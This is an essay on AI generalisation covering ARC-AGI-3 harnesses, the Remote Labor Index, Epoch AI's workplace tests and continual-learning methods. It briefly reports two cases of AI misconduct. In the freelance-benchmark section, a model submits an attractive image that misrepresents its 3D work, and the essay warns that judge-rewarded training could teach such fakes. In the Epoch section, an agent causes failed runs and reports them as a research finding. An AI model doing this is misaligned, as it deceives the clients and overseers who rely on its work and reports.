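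When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote programs. In the maze game tu93, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat, and then modelled the moving patrols. It also wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. The Schema team had to tell its models to work this way, but Astra seems to have needed only the tools.

### Model or harness

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, argues that the adapter was responsible for Astra's high score. The best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Constantin also pointed out that many reports, including one in The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different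 harnesses.

That correction is fair, but the headline goes too far. OpenAI's launch material, as quoted in a forum comment by intenex, estimated that Sol would score roughly 30 per cent with the newer harness. If that is about right, the model affects the score more than the harness does. Replacing Sol with Astra raises the score by 55 points with the standard harness and by about 70 with the newer one, while replacing the harness raises it by about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra.

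The adapter lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts and a summary of what happened, as any human player does. It contains no information about the games and no strategy for playing them, so it doesn't add some of its author's intelligence to the score, as a harness written with the public games in mind does. ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win with the standard harness by choosing which notes to keep. That is a reasonable test of note-taking, but it gives the model a handicap that the human players did not have.

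The result with reasoning set to "none" is harder to interpret. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so the benefit may have come mostly from a better record of the game. Astra's standard score was also higher with no reasoning than with a low amount (35.2 per cent against 17.5 per cent). Without private reasoning, Astra may have written more of its reasoning in the visible notes that the standard harness keeps, but ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

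### What Astra's score says about generalisation

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeting the model with "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition. ARC Prize uses the term to mean a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

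Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet brought forward a forecast of when AGI would arrive and said that progress had been twice as fast as expected. This is a considerable change from the earlier view that models can't cope with any unfamiliar game.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the result for a different reason. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, and Astra was now writing them. He thought the main question was how robust this ability is, and expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Little is known about how Astra works inside, so the only way to find out is to test it in other settings.

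The games do at least test whether the ability extends to unfamiliar rules, because each game has its own rules and Astra had not seen the semi-private games. It had to build a new model of each game and extend it as later levels combined or added rules. Its performance on these games is therefore much stronger evidence of generalisation than a high score on the public set. But all the games use a grid, a small set of controls and the same general format, which a language model could become good at through practice.

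A developer could easily produce that practice by having a model write thousands of similar games, play them, and train on the attempts that succeed, since a program can detect when a level is finished. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Its policy is to discount scores that come from training on lookalike games, but it can only do so if it knows about the training. ARC Prize did not say in its analysis whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, and OpenAI does not appear to have said either.

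Counting actions can't show whether a model did well because it had practised on similar games. Chollet's definition of intelligence measures how efficiently a learner learns, given its prior knowledge and practice, but the action count covers only what happens inside one game. A model that had played a million invented games would look just as efficient as one that had played none, if both took the same number of actions. Models from three companies have now done well, which makes a secret known only to OpenAI a less likely explanation, but all three companies could still have trained their models on games of this kind.

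ARC Prize notes another limit, which applies however a system was trained. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and they are closed, with fixed rules and a definite end. This makes them ideal for a world model written as a program, because one failed prediction disproves a rule, and a program with every rule right can be used to plan perfectly. In a market, by contrast, a seller may get different answers to the same offer from two customers, and neither answer shows that the seller's idea of the market was wrong. An agent learning to sell would have to estimate how often each outcome happens, from far fewer attempts than would be ideal, and decide for itself what a good result is.

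## Paid freelance projects, and whether models must learn on the job

A freelancer's client usually decides whether the work is good enough by looking at it, and seldom by applying a rule that a program could check. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how often agents meet that standard on real projects. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent in November 2026. These projects come with all the information the agent needs, whereas many jobs depend on things a worker learns only after starting.

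### How the index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, the files needed to start and the work a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

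The agent gets the brief and the starting files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. An almost finished animation gets no partial credit.

The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but agreement was easy to reach because the first agents failed nearly every project. Two judges who rejected every project would have agreed completely. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves.

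In about 400 evaluations of those first agents, 45.6 per cent of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete, 17.6 per cent had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8 per cent were inconsistent from one file to another. One video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and one house looked different in different 3D views. Many failures occurred because the agents could not check their own work, especially when that meant inspecting a building or playing a game. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and interactive charts.

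The time a project took people was a poor guide to its difficulty for models. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they still failed at transcribing music and at testing a game by playing it.

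One July project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show that model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. An automated judge that the Center had tuned on earlier AI models passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.25 per cent. An AI model rewarded by such a judge during training could learn to produce attractive fakes.

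### Why the score rose

| Model | Results published | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3 |

The November figures come from the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which accompanied *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1 per cent, but that early result covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains.

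Part of the rise between October and July came from a better harness. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The Center for AI Safety also added search by repeated revision, with a second agent as the verifier. This agent opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent them back for changes until it approved them or the money ran out.

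Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same kind of critic. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often. Its larger budget mainly covered its higher price, so most of the gap probably came from the difference between the models.

Fable 5.2's score was more than double Fable 5.1's. This may be because it was trained on more kinds of work, or because it is better at work it was never trained on. Anthropic's table does not break the scores down by kind of project. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for 3D, hardware and animation, which would fit heavy training on design work. But the model's score for reading charts without tools also rose, from 44.8 to 73.4 per cent. Better vision would help an agent check floor plans, logos and animations even if it had trained on none of them.

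The index keeps 230 of its projects private, so a model can't memorise them. But similar projects are cheap. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each piece of past work, and at that price a laboratory could buy 10,000 for $410,000. Judging the model's attempts at them would cost extra.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to automate all of today's remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to automate new jobs too. A calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did sums but could not do the jobs they moved on to. The condition about overfitting matters because an agent trained on every current kind of freelance work could score 100 per cent and still be unable to do a new kind. To tell whether an agent had overfitted, one would need to know what its developer had trained it on, or test it on kinds of work that did not exist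 when it was trained.

### What only one workplace knows

The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and its organisers removed any without a self-contained brief. Employees rarely get such a brief. Patel's biologist, for instance, had to recognise macrophages on one laboratory's slides, a task too small to justify its own training run.

Patel adds that a job involves a hundred such judgements a day, which differ between people and from day to day. Nobody could list them in advance, even with an unlimited training budget. A human assistant doesn't need the list, because a remark such as "that one is only stain" is enough to correct a whole class of mistakes.

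This is a strong argument against relying only on training before release, but a weaker one against agents that can look things up. Much local knowledge is written down, and Patel accepts that a model could read a company's messages and files in minutes. The biologist could also put fifty labelled images in the prompt. The difficult part is knowledge that nobody has written down, or that people can recognise but not explain.

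In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, and judged their output by the standards the group applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at judgement or at picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

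Epoch has begun to automate making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right first time. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models, nor any of four others, met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch is only one workplace, and a cluttered chart could reflect either poor design sense or a failure to learn the house style. Even so, the models had the examples and didn't use them well, so access to local knowledge is not always enough.

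### Keeping everything in context

The simplest proposal is to let the model remember more. Patel describes the optimists' case in the June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. People often say new employees take six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its context. In-context learning needs very few examples.

The difficulty is memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. By Patel's estimate, an hour of video takes about a million tokens, which at that rate would fill 320 gigabytes. The weights are far more compact. Llama's 70 billion weights of 16 bits each came from training on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at

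(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The context therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. Newer designs reduce this by compressing old material or using only parts of it, and Patel doesn't think memory design is the main obstacle. A second problem is that, as Amodei remarked, models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, so a model may store six months of work and still use it badly.

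An agent can also keep notes. GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games using its earlier reasoning and a summary of what had happened, and Frieder's agents saved confirmed rules in files. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill, and compares them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and write advice for the next. The comparison suits some skills better than others. In its next session, an agent could read in a note that pale dots in this laboratory are debris, but the note might not help much with a dot that is only slightly pale.

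### Training a model to match itself

On-policy self-distillation moves what a model learned in a session into its weights. The teacher is the model with the session in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The student writes an answer, and training shifts the student's prediction at each token towards the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this can work because a model with extra information may judge an answer better than it could write one unaided.

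*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training lowers:

loss(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t D( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

Here x is the task, c is the session's context, and y is the student's answer, which has |y| tokens. y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. π_θ gives the student's probabilities for the next token and π_T the teacher's. D is the KL divergence, which compares the two over every token v in the vocabulary:

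D = Σ_v π_θ(v) · log( π_θ(v) / π_T(v) )

Suppose the biologist has spent an afternoon correcting the model, and it has learned that pale dots are debris. It is then shown a new pale dot. Without the corrections in its context, the model (the student) gives "macrophage" a probability of 0.8 and "debris" 0.2. With them, the same model (the teacher) gives 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at that token is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. Training changes almost nothing on the words leading up to the answer, such as "This dot is", because student and teacher already give them nearly the same probabilities.

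Patel likes this method partly because it needs no program to check the result, and partly because it gives feedback at every token, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may give a single pass or fail for a whole attempt. It also avoids a problem with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the session itself, which would train the model to recite the whole conversation when only one or two lessons from it were useful.

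The method has worked in experiments. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) used it to teach a model new information from articles. The student reached 89 per cent accuracy when the teacher saw both an article and a worked answer, and 75 per cent when the teacher saw only the article. A workplace can't always supply worked answers, so the lower figure may be closer to what it could expect.

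The student can learn only what the teacher understood, so if Astra had distilled its Epoch experiment, it might have learned its own false finding. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) found that the choice of context could change the direction of an update as well as its size, and that a larger disagreement between teacher and student did not necessarily make the update more useful. Long answers are also a problem, because once the student makes a mistake, the rest of the answer follows from it and the teacher's feedback on that part is of little use. One remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards.

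Forgetting is harder to avoid. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) studies it in a simplified model that uses the same weights for every input, so an update for one input affects all the others. How much the update disturbs an old task depends on how similar the old inputs are to the new ones. The biologist's lesson might therefore leave the model's French intact but make it misjudge slides from another laboratory, where pale dots are macrophages.

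Giving each laboratory its own copy of the weights would prevent this, but each copy could then learn only from that laboratory's data. The deployed systems that learn from use avoid that shortage by teaching every user's copy the same thing. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits in the programming tool Cursor, trains on which suggestions programmers accept. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, it handles more than 400 million requests a day, all serving that objective. A programmer making 400 requests a day would need about 2,700 years to produce as much data as Cursor Tab collects in a day. Learning one person's habits should take far less data than learning to predict edits in general, but Patel knew of no deployed model that learned different things for different users.

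### Dreaming

If real experience is scarce, a model could build a simulation of the work it has seen, practise in it and update its weights, a process Patel calls "dreaming". The user of a coding agent might type a command at the end of the day, and the agent would use a lot of computing power to practise the kind of problem that user works on. This would be test-time training on a much larger scale than retraining on one puzzle.

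The best evidence comes from games. EfficientZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns Atari games from about two hours of play, and Patel expects it would beat a human novice given the same two hours. It needs little real play because, for each step in the real game, it simulates dozens in its own model of the game. Language models can already build some of what they would need to learn this way. DeepSeek's agent wrote thousands of practice tasks, with programs to check the solutions, and agents in ARC-AGI-3 wrote working simulations of games that were new to them, although they used the simulations to plan and did not retrain on them.

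Patel acknowledges that an office or a laboratory is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. A simulation also contains only what its builder knows. If the model hasn't yet learned how this laboratory's macrophages differ from debris, the slides it generates will get that difference wrong, and practising on them will reinforce the mistake. Dreaming looks more useful for skills where the rules are clear but hard to apply, such as finding a quicker way through a company's booking system.

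### Sutton and Javed's alternative

Richard Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* recommended search and learning, objects to having a separate training phase. He and Khurram Javed, a former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they explain their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

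This directly challenges dreaming and the practice environments that laboratories buy. A supporter of simulation could reply that a simulation only has to include the part of the world that matters for tomorrow's work, and that the agent can correct it each evening. Which side is right probably depends on the job, because markets change faster than booking systems.

Forgetting is also a danger for a model that never stops learning. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm the two have worked on. The algorithm keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. But a network that can keep learning could still forget what it learned before. The interview describes a research programme and includes no results from a large model. The two aim to build a trillion-parameter system that learns all the time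 and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

They also face the shortage of data that Cursor Tab avoids. An agent that learns from its own experience may see a given mistake only once, but ordinary weight updates need many examples. Continuous learning also makes testing harder because a model that changes its weights every day, unlike one of Drexler's services, soon differs from the version people tested.

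### Finding out what to train on

These proposals combine the two routes to broad capability. In Patel's forecast for the end of 2027, an agent trained with RLVR works alongside a person for a week. If the person approves of the result, the developer distils what the agent learned into the base model, perhaps with some dreaming as well. The next version starts with those skills and can take on work slightly further from its original training.

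This is still training on particular tasks, but nobody has to predict the tasks in advance. The agent discovers the laboratory's rule for pale dots by trying labels and being corrected, and training then lets it apply the rule quickly and with little compute. Patel's dilemma about skills built in before release becomes less serious, because those skills make the agent competent enough to start the job.

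The approval at the end of the week is a weak safeguard. A single yes or no covers perhaps thousands of decisions, so a biologist who is happy with the week's work may also approve a mistake that nobody has noticed. Self-distillation would then copy the mistake into the model's weights.

Patel expects diminishing returns from pooling experience. A thousand agents working as consultants would each contribute a great deal, but the millionth would rarely learn anything important that the others had missed. This applies to knowledge that many workplaces share. One laboratory's slides would be as unfamiliar to the millionth agent as to the first, and it would still have to learn them from the few corrections that one biologist has time to make.
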